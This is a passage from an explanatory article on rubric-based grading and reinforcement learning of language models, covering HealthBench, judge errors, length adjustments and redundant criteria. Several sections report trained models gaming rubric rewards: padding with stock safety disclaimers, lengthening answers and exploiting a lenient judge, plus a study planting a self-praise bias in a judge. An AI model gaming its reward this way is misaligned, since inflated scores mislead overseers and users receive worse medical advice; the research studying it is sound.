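| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Has a certain style or manner | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **76.1%** |
| Is correct when the judge checks it | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Avoids something | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **22.5%** |

The remaining 1% or so fits neither group. Presence criteria include style as well as content. For example, "Uses clear, jargon-free language" counts as presence, though it concerns how well the answer communicates. Without the style criteria, content accounts for about 67% of the points in HealthBench and 79% in RubricHub, which is close to the 80% in the fever example.

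The figures support the claim that rubrics consist mostly of presence criteria, but they don't show that this is mainly because failures are hard to list. RubricHub deliberately leaves out negative criteria. The physicians writing for HealthBench could use penalties, and they gave absence criteria more than twice the share that RubricHub does. At least part of RubricHub's imbalance therefore comes from a reversible design decision. But the physicians still put about three quarters of their points on presence criteria, so the tendency doesn't come from that decision alone.

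Another likely cause is that models wrote both training collections from reference or sample answers. A good answer contains many facts that can each become a criterion, but no examples of the mistakes it avoids.

### A model trained on these rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues then used group-relative reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. They trained on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, with 16 answers from the model to each prompt, and tested on separate prompts. The four main runs paired each subject with each of two training judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with those of a panel of three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker and cheaper judge, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical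 verdicts and 76% of science verdicts, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

The medical run with the stronger judge is the most informative because judging errors interfere least there. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met, weighted by points, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. All of that decline came from criteria about avoiding something, where the share met fell by 6.3 percentage points. For criteria that required the judge to verify correctness, the share met rose by 2.9 percentage points.

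The gains were largest on criteria that were easy to meet. Safety disclaimers, which can be much the same in every answer, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Topic mentions rose from 35.0% to 58.4%, and lists of particular items from 28.0% to 46.1%. Specific facts, which the model has to know, rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%. Disclaimers make up 8.4% of the points but account for more than a fifth of the total improvement.

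The effective weights penalized this strategy little. The improvement on presence criteria added about 13.4 points to a score out of 100 (0.902 × 14.9). If the model had then failed every absence criterion, it would have lost only about 4.4 points (0.086 × 51.6) and still finished about nine points above where it started.

The answers also grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. They contained more factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. To see whether these changes went together, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each prompt's answers at eight stages of training. They subtracted the prompt's average from each measurement so that differences in difficulty between prompts would not distort the result. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). Meeting absence criteria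 had almost no relation to length.

Meeting presence criteria, however, had no relation to the proportion of claims that were wrong (−0.01). The extra errors therefore seem to come mainly from making more claims, rather than from each claim being less reliable. The number of errors may still matter more to a patient than the proportion, because three false statements can do more harm than one, even among three times as many true ones.

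The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because presence scores, length and claim counts all rose during training. Any two quantities that rise together over eight stages will correlate, whether or not one causes the other. Subtracting each prompt's average removes differences between prompts but not this shared trend.

### Judge error as a separate cause

A model can also raise its score by finding answers that the training judge wrongly credits. A better judge can fix that problem, but not a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the two problems separately. At checkpoints 25 training steps apart, they took the criteria the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

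With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of what the model appeared to learn earned credit only from its own judge. With GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The medical model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 under the weaker judge, then fell to 0.277, while under the stronger judge it reached 0.316.

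Across the four runs, the judges wrongly credited 53,447 criteria. In 36% of these cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, such as naming two symptoms when the criterion required three. In another 35%, the answer only implied the required point, or stated it without a reason or qualification that the criterion required. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the precise point. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, in nearly the same proportions. The large share of errors involving compound criteria is another reason to split them.

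Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested judges more directly by taking 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and having GPT-5.5 delete the required content, leaving the generic statements around it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases it had credited before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. A judge this lenient rewards vague statements in place of the facts the rubric lists, so training on its scores could produce answers that are wordy without being thorough.

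A faulty judge can also spoil training even if the rubric stays the same. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge, such as a bonus for self-praise in answers. A small model trained with this bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for the same model trained without it and 42.8 before any training.

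Some definitions of reward hacking cover flaws in the judge but not in the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines it as catering to the training judge's preferences, and detects it by comparing that judge with a stronger one on the same criteria. If both judges apply a lopsided rubric correctly, the comparison won't reveal the imbalance. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training begins.

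### Preferences with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether the rubric itself favoured worse answers. They had the reference panel of three judges compare the trained and untrained models on 500 medical prompts, once with the rubric and once without. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. Because the panel applied the rubric itself, mistakes by the training judge cannot explain why the trained model did better with the rubric.

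In the rubric-free comparison, each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders and rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The table's last column shows the changes when the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts.

| Average rating | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
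| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Completeness improved, conciseness collapsed, and the judges considered the trade a bad one. All three judges gave lower overall ratings to the trained model.

The conflict was milder on HealthBench. Excluding ties, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on about 68% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on about 57%. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to HealthBench's larger share of absence criteria. That could explain why judges with the rubric preferred the trained model less often, but not why the rubric-free ratings fell less, because those judges never saw HealthBench's criteria and the model never trained on them. A simpler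 explanation is that the answers grew less on HealthBench, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

Using a stronger judge in training reduced the fall in overall rating but did not eliminate it. Across the four runs, the rating fell by 2.26 in medicine with the weaker judge and by 0.95 with the stronger one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weaker judge and by 0.31 with the stronger one. Even the smaller falls cannot be attributed entirely to the rubrics, because the stronger judge also made errors that the model could learn from.

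### Whether the rubric-free judges are right

The comparison treats the rubric-free verdict as the better measure of quality, but some of those judges' preference for the untrained model may come from their prompt. They had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score an answer that "lists many items but gets several wrong" below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it also comes very close to describing how the two models differ.

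The scale for factual correctness counts errors regardless of answer length. An answer with one or two minor errors gets a 5, one with three or four errors gets a 3, and one with five or more gets a 1. If 5% of claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims has one error and gets a 5, while an answer with 60 claims has three and gets a 3. Some of the 0.85 fall in correctness could therefore come from longer answers, without the model becoming less accurate per claim.

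No clinicians compared the whole answers. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel's verdicts on single criteria against those of medical and science experts, and found the panel about as reliable as human graders usually are. That check doesn't establish that the panel weighs completeness against brevity as a doctor or patient would.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how much the choice of rubric-free judge can matter. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on rubrics in four subjects, with three random seeds per subject. Two judges compared answers from the trained and untrained models without seeing a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and pairs where the verdict changed with answer order.

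| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The medical reversal also appears with a different model, different judges and repeated runs. The repeated runs matter because Mahmoud and colleagues could run each configuration only once, so chance in training might have affected their result. In science, however, the two judges reached opposite conclusions about the same answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes this to DeepSeek-V4-Pro judging the extra completeness worth the length, while GPT-5.6-luna did not. In writing, both judges preferred the trained model almost every time, even though the writing rubrics are long too. A long list of criteria therefore doesn't always produce a worse model. The claim that more material makes answers worse is well supported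 for medical advice but fails for creative and practical writing.

All of these models are also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues trained 14- and 32-billion versions too, which they found exploited the weaker judge's errors to much the same extent, but they report the comparison with and without the rubric only for the 7-billion model. A more capable model might work extra facts into a well-organised answer where a small one appends them, but these experiments don't show whether it would.

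### Adding a missing criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and propose adding targeted negative criteria as a next step. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes an experiment of this kind, which added one fixed criterion to every medical rubric. The criterion required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, and it carried between a sixth and a third of the total points, depending on the prompt. The experiment then measured "appropriateness" as the score on a set of physician-written HealthBench criteria kept out of training, one of which concerns whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text.

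The untrained model scored 54.1 for appropriateness. Training on the original rubrics lowered this to 26.0, while training with the extra criterion lowered it only to 34.2. Adding the criterion recovered 8.2 of the 28.1 points lost, with no loss of coverage. This is causal evidence that a missing criterion contributes to the problem, but it limits how much of the problem this omission explains. The test was generous, because the new criterion covers nearly the same things that the appropriateness score measures.

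The added criterion might have done more with a better judge. A stronger judge reviewed a sample of the untrained model's answers that the training judge had failed on this criterion, and found 52% of those verdicts unwarranted. The training judge also responded mostly to length. It failed 54% of the untrained model's answers as they stood, 82% after the researchers added terms from the rubric, and only 57% after they deleted the most important sentence. A broad quality criterion is easy to write in advance, but this judge applied it largely as a penalty for extra detail and barely penalized the loss of the main advice.

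Including a criterion for brevity doesn't guarantee that training will preserve brevity either. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) reports that scores on conciseness criteria fell steadily while the total rubric score rose. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which classifies faults in medical benchmarks, lists "missing criteria" and "hackable" as separate defects, because a rubric may include every requirement the prompt implies and still let an answer score well without being much better. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes most of the problem to adding up the points, which lets a model make up for a missed judgment by meeting easier criteria.

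## Longer answers and more complete answers

Answers often get longer as rubric scores rise, as they did in Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs, but this doesn't establish what the extra length contributes. People who say that a benchmark "rewards length" may mean that judges like long text even when it adds nothing, or that longer answers meet more criteria because they contain more. Defenders of long answers also claim that the added material helps the person asking.

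Each claim calls for a different response. If judges simply like length, the benchmark needs better judges. If longer answers meet more criteria without being better, the problem is in the rubric or in how its points are combined. If longer answers are better, they deserve their higher scores.

### Testing the three claims

Answer A in the fever example is three sentences long. Suppose someone rewrites it at three times the length without adding any facts, warnings or instructions. If the judge gives the longer version credit for content criteria that A failed, the judge is responding to length itself. This is the cleanest test of whether a judge prefers longer answers, because the two versions differ only in length.

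Suppose the writer instead adds two sentences on taking a temperature and continuing to offer feeds. The new version meets two more criteria, and a judge with no preference for longer answers would credit both. To show that longer answers score higher because they meet more criteria, researchers would need to trace the extra points to particular criteria and have people confirm that the longer answers meet them.

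Neither test shows whether the two sentences helped. To find out, researchers could ask paediatricians to choose between the versions without seeing the criteria, or ask parents to read one version and say what they would do next. If parents who read the longer version were slower to realise that the baby needs to be seen, the additions would have made the answer worse while raising its score.

A correlation between length and score is compatible with all three claims, so it can't distinguish between them. Most of the published evidence on rubrics and length either consists of such correlations or concerns coverage and judge preference together.

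### OpenAI's length adjustment

OpenAI treats length as a known problem with its own benchmark. According to its system card *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), which reports the new model's test results, longer answers may be better when they add valuable information, but they also have more chances to meet positive criteria. Unnecessary length can make an answer less useful, and a developer could use long answers to raise a score artificially. This reasoning doesn't assume that judges prefer long text.

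The company therefore reports scores after a length adjustment. To set its size, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and measured how the score changed with the length of the final answer. Varying the setting lets researchers compare a model with itself, so that a long-winded but capable model doesn't make length look more valuable than it is. OpenAI then fits a straight line. If $L$ is the answer's length in characters and $p$ is the measured number of points per 500 characters, on a scale of 0 to 100, the adjustment is

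$$\text{adjusted score}=\text{score}-p\cdot\frac{L-2000}{500}.$$

Answers of 2,000 characters, roughly 300 words of English, keep their scores, while longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them. Before this adjustment, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1 on HealthBench with answers averaging 1,514 characters, 486 below the 2,000 mark. At 2.99 points per 500 characters, the adjustment adds 486/500 × 2.99 ≈ 2.9 points, which gives the published score of 55.0.

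OpenAI measured a separate rate for each of four tests. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations, HealthBench Consensus uses a small set of criteria that physicians agreed on, and HealthBench Professional covers questions from clinicians. The table shows the August results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Points per 500 characters | Average length | Score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
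| HealthBench | 2.99 | 1,514 | 52.1 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 1,450 | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 2,894 | 56.6 | 54.0 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 1,511 | 95.3 | 95.5 |

The measured rate is good evidence that asking a model to write more raises its HealthBench score, but it doesn't show why. Scores would rise with length whether the judge favors length, the extra text meets more criteria, or the longer answers are better, and the adjustment removes the gain in each case. An adjusted score is best read as an estimate of what a model would have scored with 2,000-character answers, assuming it gains from length at the average rate, though users still receive answers of the original length.

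### Effects on progress and rankings

The length adjustment can account for much of a reported improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.6 points higher on HealthBench after adjustment than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT, and 1.2 points higher before adjustment. The other 2.4 points came from its answers being 408 characters shorter. This can be a real improvement, since a model that covers slightly more in fewer words is probably more pleasant to use, but a reader who saw only the adjusted scores might attribute the whole 3.6 points to better medical knowledge.

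It can also change which model comes first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, uses the same four rates and gives these HealthBench results. (OpenAI has released more than one version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and its figures here differ from those in the August card.)

| Model | Score | Average length | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 |
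| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.4 | 1,930 | 55.8 |

GPT-6 Astra is third before adjustment and first after it. GPT-5.6 Sol starts 2.8 points behind GPT-5.5 and ends half a point ahead.

These rankings depend on the rate and not on the neutral point, because moving the neutral point from 2,000 characters to 1,000 would lower every model's HealthBench score by the same 5.98 points. GPT-5.5's answers are 549 characters longer than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and the two models would tie at a rate of about 2.55 points per 500 characters, which is about 15% below OpenAI's estimate of 2.99. GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Terra is more secure because it holds at any rate above about 1.7.

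OpenAI also cautions that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models, beyond which score differences are mostly random. A half-point lead that depends on the exact rate is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also reports results for HealthBench and HealthBench Professional. Anyone comparing scores across companies should first check that both sets have had the same adjustment, or none. On HealthBench Professional, adjustment lowers GPT-6 Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7, and that 3.5-point drop is almost as large as its 4.2-point adjusted lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

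### Why listing can still pay

In the fever example, answer A still scores lower than B after the adjustment. Suppose A is 300 characters long and scores 50 out of 100, while B is 4,000 characters long and scores 80. At the HealthBench rate, A gains 10.2 points and B loses 12.0, so B still wins by 68.0 to 60.2. With these scores, the two answers would tie only if B were about 5,000 characters longer than A.

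The rate is an average over everything a model adds when it writes at greater length, and much of that text meets no criterion. A passage that does meet one can gain far more points than are deducted for its length. In a rubric of ten equal criteria, each is worth 10 points, enough to offset the deduction for about 1,700 characters. The deduction for a sentence such as "Keep offering feeds" is almost zero. The adjustment therefore discourages padding, but a model could still pack more of the items rubrics tend to contain into fewer words, producing a shorter answer with the same tilt toward listable content.

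The number of criteria also affects this calculation. In a rubric of thirty equal criteria, each is worth 3.3 points, so a 500-character passage that meets one of them gains only slightly more than the 2.99 points it loses for length. A fixed rate therefore discourages added length more on a long rubric than on a short one, even though a long rubric has more criteria to meet. OpenAI measures one rate per test, not one per prompt, although HealthBench rubrics vary greatly in length.

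GPT-6 Astra's prompts did not mention the adjustment, so no instruction about scoring led it to shorten its answers. The adjustment could still have influenced the answers through training, since developers know how the company will report the results.

### The small penalty on HealthBench Consensus

The Consensus rate seems at first to be the best available evidence that coverage, rather than judge preference, explains the length effect. An extra 500 characters add only 0.20 points on Consensus, about a fifteenth of what they add on HealthBench as a whole. If judges simply preferred long text, they should favor it on both tests. The coverage explanation predicts a small rate on Consensus, because a few agreed criteria about important matters leave little for additional facts to satisfy.

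But Consensus scores are already around 95, which leaves little room to gain points by any means. One rough way to allow for this is to divide each rate by the points GPT-5.6 Sol was missing in August. By that measure, 500 characters were worth about 6.2% of the 47.9 points missing on HealthBench and about 4.3% of the 4.7 points missing on Consensus. This reduces the fifteenfold difference between the rates to a ratio of about one and a half.

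This calculation is rough, because OpenAI measured the rates on several models and some of the missing points may be impossible for any model to get, but it suggests that the ceiling could explain most of the gap. The same calculation gives 5.4% for HealthBench Hard and 3.4% for HealthBench Professional. Scores on Professional have plenty of room to improve, yet added length raises them relatively little. Its rubrics may leave less to gain by adding material, but its answers are also nearly twice as long to begin with, and the first 2,000 characters of an answer probably add more to the score than the next 2,000.

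A model that scores poorly on Consensus would provide a better test because it has many points left to gain. If its score hardly changed when it wrote longer answers, that would be strong evidence against judge preference.

### Writers who differ in length but not in score

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) compared answer length and score on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered every question at three levels of reasoning effort, producing six sets of answers. The same six configurations of model and effort level then graded all the answers against the examiners' scoring standards, which were an official answer, explicit criteria, or both, where the examining board had published them.

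Within a question, longer answers tended to score higher. The median rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74 for each of the six judges. Taken alone, these correlations suggest that the judges strongly rewarded length.

Between writers, however, the longer answers scored only slightly higher on average. Claude Sonnet 5's answers averaged about 520 characters and scored 0.875, while GPT-5.6 Luna's averaged about 230 and scored 0.868. GPT-5.6 Luna had both the lowest and the highest average scores among the six sets, 0.790 and 0.934, and its answers improved with effort while staying about the same length. At high effort, its answers averaged 234 characters and scored 0.055 higher than Claude Sonnet 5's, which averaged 538.

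A made-up case shows how both patterns can hold at once. Two writers each produce three answers to the same question, meeting four, six and eight of ten criteria. The terse writer uses 50 characters on each criterion and the wordy one uses 115.

| Criteria met | Score | Terse writer | Wordy writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 0.4 | 200 characters | 460 characters |
| 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 300 characters | 690 characters |
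| 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 400 characters | 920 characters |
| **Average** | **0.6** | **300 characters** | **690 characters** |

Each writer's longer answers score higher because they contain more. Across all six answers, the rank correlation between length and score is 0.48. Yet the wordy writer's answers are 2.3 times as long on average and earn the same average score. Longer answers score higher when they meet more criteria, but not when the writer only uses more words for each criterion. Lin describes the examination result as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups vanishes or reverses in a comparison of the groups' totals.

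This is evidence for coverage and against a large judge preference for length, but the equal averages could hide a smaller preference if Claude Sonnet 5's answers were slightly worse and a slight bonus for length made up for it. Because only two models wrote the answers, the effect of length can't be separated from the effects of other differences between the models. Rewriting each model's answers at the other's length, with the content unchanged, would isolate the effect of length.

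The examination setting also limits how far the result applies to HealthBench. No question had more than four criteria, and many had an official answer that fixed what was required. Once an answer included that, adding text could not raise its score. A medical rubric with a dozen content criteria, several on matters the person never asked about, gives a wordy answer many more chances to score points. No human marker scored the answers, so the study cannot show whether the more complete ones were better for a reader.

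Lin's other experiments suggest that an explicit standard makes judges more consistent and less generous. When judges lost the criteria but kept the official answer, their agreement was essentially unchanged. When they lost both, agreement fell from 0.888 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable, and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. This comparison doesn't show whether longer answers gained more than shorter ones.

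Yu and colleagues, who extract weighted scoring points from reference answers, report results that offer some support for this view. On a set of review summaries, they grouped answers by length and looked at groups in which length was a poor guide to quality. In those groups, the scoring points still matched the reference ranking better than broad ratings did. However, the ranking came from GPT-4o, which may itself be biased towards longer answers.

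### Rubric training that shortened answers

In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) report a case in which training on rubrics did not lengthen answers, which suggests that rubrics do not always reward additions. They grouped similar criteria from HealthBench's physician-written rubrics and condensed them into 29 general ones, such as not inventing clinical information, asking for missing details, and recognising an emergency. A model selects the relevant criteria for each prompt, 11.5 on average. An answer gains a point for each positive criterion it meets and loses one for each negative criterion that applies, and the training program divides the total by the number of criteria selected.

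Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with this reward and with several alternatives. The table gives the average length of the final answers in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

| Training reward | Criteria per prompt | Average length | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 683 tokens | – |
| Five fixed criteria | 5 | 601 tokens | −12% |
| Physicians' rubrics from HealthBench | 10.5 | 425 tokens | −38% |
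| Health-SCORE | 11.5 | 364 tokens | −47% |

The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench are the most informative comparison because about three quarters of their points reward an answer for including something. Training on them still shortened the average answer by more than a third. Having more criteria didn't lead to longer answers either, since the five fixed criteria produced the smallest reduction. Training on a list of criteria therefore doesn't always lengthen answers, even when the list mostly rewards content.

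The type of task probably explains much of this. Yang and colleagues trained on HealthBench's health data tasks, many of which involve writing or restructuring clinical documents. In their published example, a user describes a child's ear infection and asks for the details as a SOAP note, a standard clinical format. The original model padded the note with invented examination findings and advice, and scored −0.25. The trained model reorganised the supplied facts in a few lines and scored 0.82. When the user has provided all the facts, an extra sentence is quite likely to be an invention, which the rubric penalises. An open question from a worried parent doesn't limit what an answer may include in this way.

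Health-SCORE also includes a criterion that an answer should not be "long, redundant, verbose", or full of unnecessary detail or jargon. If it is one of 11 or 12 selected criteria, it makes up about 9% of the score, and unlike a per-character penalty, it applies only when the judge considers the answer too long. The criteria also appear in the model's prompt during training, so the model may write shorter answers partly because the prompt tells it to be brief. Neither explanation accounts for the shorter answers with the physicians' rubrics, unless enough of those rubrics also discourage verbosity.

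Brevity doesn't fully explain the improvement. Yang and colleagues also put the selected criteria in GPT-5's prompt, without training it, and graded its answers with HealthBench's own rubrics. Its score rose from 0.23 to 0.50 for awareness of context and from 0.54 to 0.65 for communication, but only from 0.57 to 0.59 for completeness. General criteria about judgment can therefore raise a rubric score mainly by improving qualities other than completeness.

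Yang and colleagues caution that a model that gives shorter answers may still take other shortcuts, such as stock phrases and needless disclaimers. Other researchers have shortened a trained model's answers without restoring their quality. Length is a useful warning sign, but checking it alone can miss problems with an answer's content.

### Checklists and experienced doctors

Medical educators encountered a similar problem with human candidates. In some clinical examinations, a candidate interviews a person playing a patient while an examiner marks a checklist of things the candidate should ask or do. The examiner can also give a global rating of the overall performance. Hodges and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise*, found that experienced clinicians scored lower than trainees on the checklists but higher on the global ratings.

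The checklists rewarded thoroughness. A trainee who works through every standard question collects most of the points, while an experienced doctor may recognise the problem early and skip questions that would no longer change the decision. In rubric terms, the trainee has better coverage. This finding is directly relevant to usefulness because the examiners preferred the performances that covered fewer checklist items.

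The global rating is open to question because examiners may be responding partly to confidence or a practised manner, and experienced doctors sometimes skip questions they should have asked. Interviews are also an imperfect comparison for written answers. A doctor who leaves out a question can return to it if something seems wrong, while a parent with a feverish baby has only what the answer contains. This is a reason to include some material an expert would consider obvious, such as the temperature that counts as a fever, but a much weaker reason to describe hospital tests.

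### The cost of a flat charge

The usual objection to a length adjustment is that it penalizes useful detail and padding equally. HealthBench's adjustment subtracts 2.99 points for an extra 500 characters, whether they explain how to adjust an insulin dose during illness or offer reassurance. OpenAI's figures show that no single penalty suits every conversation. The penalty on the 1,000 Hard conversations is 3.92, so if the overall penalty of 2.99 is an average over all 5,000, the penalty on the other 4,000 must be around 2.8. It would presumably vary much more between individual prompts. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may need a sentence, while someone comparing treatments for cancer may need several pages.

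Useful detail often gains more points by meeting criteria than it loses to the length adjustment, but only if the rubric's writer thought of the detail in advance. Suppose the parent in the fever example mentions that the baby was born six weeks early, and an answer explains why that makes prompt care even more important. None of the ten criteria covers this, so the explanation earns no points and the adjustment deducts for every character of it. A paragraph on hospital tests, which the rubric does cover, still gains more points than it loses. The deduction falls most heavily on detail that suits this particular baby, because a rubric's writer is least likely to have listed it.

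## Overlapping criteria and repeated credit

A length adjustment lowers the scores of long answers, but a sentence can still earn points more than once if several criteria reward it. *Rubric Dropout* prints an example from RubricHub. The prompt asks at what age children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Two sentences could answer it, but the rubric has 16 criteria. Two reward the peak age of two to three years, two reward the wider range of about six months to five or six years, three reward noting that the injury becomes rare in older children, and four concern the anatomy behind it. One of those four requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Only two criteria reward a brief answer that keeps to the question.

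Removing repeated criteria would raise the effective weight of brevity. But someone first has to tell them apart from criteria that only sound alike or tend to be met together.

### Restatements, special cases and companions

Two criteria may state one requirement in different words. If the fever rubric contained both "says that the baby needs urgent medical care" and "tells the parent to have the baby seen straight away", the same sentence would earn both points. A reward and a penalty can also overlap. The guidelines in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) treat a criterion that rewards doing something and one that penalises failing to do it as overlapping. If a rubric includes both, an answer that omits the advice misses the reward and also incurs the penalty. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) instructs its expert rubric writers that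 two criteria must never penalise the same error.

One criterion may also be a special case of another. "Gives appropriate safety advice" covers "advises against giving fever medicine first", so the medicine advice earns credit under both. This overlap is sometimes appropriate. If a rubric gives one point for advising medical care and another for advising it today, the two criteria form a scale from zero to two points for increasingly useful advice.

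Good answers often meet several distinct requirements at once. An answer that defines a fever will often also explain how to take a temperature. These are separate pieces of advice, so rewarding both is not double counting.

Aich and colleagues propose a useful test for redundancy. A criterion is redundant if removing it would change how points are allocated but not what the rubric checks. They don't count two criteria as redundant just because they are related, as when one checks whether an answer has citations and the other checks whether those citations support its claims. They do count any criterion that another fully covers, which seems too strict for a deliberate scale like the one above.

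### Why correlation can't identify a repeat

Another way to look for repeats is to grade many answers and see which criteria pass and fail together. Two made-up cases show why this isn't enough.

Verdicts alone can't show whether two correlated criteria repeat a single requirement or test different ones. Suppose half the answers to a prompt are careful and half are careless, and the two criteria test different requirements. Careful answers meet each requirement 90% of the time and careless ones 10% of the time, independently within each group, and the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that the criteria are two wordings of a single requirement, which half the answers meet, and that the judge gets each verdict right 90% of the time, with independent errors. In both cases, on average, 41 answers in 100 pass both criteria, 41 fail both and 18 pass only one, giving a correlation of 0.64.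 Merging the criteria would lose a real requirement in the first case but only remove a repeat in the second.

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) measures the redundancy of a set of criteria as the highest positive rank correlation between any two of them, so it would treat these cases alike. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) found that every pair of its five criteria had a correlation of at least 0.45 across 210 attempts by AI agents, but that each criterion still added distinct information to the decision whether to accept the work.

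A better check first accounts for the overall quality of each answer. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, can estimate that quality and test whether two verdicts agree more than quality alone predicts. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) applied this check to rubrics. Among the pairs of criteria with the most similar wording, the share that remained dependent after this adjustment was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points higher than chance would produce, so some similar criteria do repeat each other. The same check would find no repetition between the two requirements in the careful-and-careless case, because quality fully explains why they go together.

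### Deleting and merging by meaning

The most cautious remedy is to delete exact copies, which do occur. *ARCO* (2026), which uses a model to write criteria for each step of an agent's work, shows one list of seven identical criteria and another with seven wordings of a single theme. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a model write criteria in five roles, such as user, domain expert and educator, and pool the lists. They remove word-for-word repeats, keeping the first copy, but leave every paraphrase in place.

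Recursive Rubric Decomposition goes further by asking a language model whether a proposed criterion overlaps with any existing one. Under its instructions, a criterion overlaps with another if it has the same intent, is broader or narrower, or shares at least 70% of the other's meaning. Criteria worded as opposites also overlap if they have the same effect, such as "be concise" and "avoid unnecessary verbosity". The filter discards an overlapping criterion instead of combining it with the existing one.

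In one published example, a user asks for an email selling a service that speeds up websites, and wants it to be as short as possible. The finished rubric has 30 criteria. One rewards saying that speed can improve search rankings and so revenue, and the next rewards the same point with "sales" in place of "revenue". Two more reward tailoring the email to the recipient's business. The rubric's first draft had seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words, whereas the final version has one criterion for concise language. If all criteria have equal weight, brevity's share of the score falls from 14% to 3%.

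A developer can also train the model that writes rubrics to produce shorter ones. In *Rubric-Arrow*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) reward a rubric for ranking the better of two answers first. When the rubrics that do so average at least five criteria, the shortest of them gets a small bonus. Average accuracy across their benchmarks was 73.1% with the bonus and 72.3% without it. They describe the bonus as discouraging redundant rubrics, but the formula only counts criteria, so a model could earn it by dropping a distinct requirement and keeping two criteria that restate each other.

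### Whitened weights

Instead of deleting criteria, a developer can give less weight to those whose scores rise and fall together. Shen, Qiu and colleagues, who developed Recursive Rubric Decomposition, do this with "whitened uniform" weights. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the criteria, a table of how strongly each pair varies together across answers. The appendix defines the weights as

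$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1},$$

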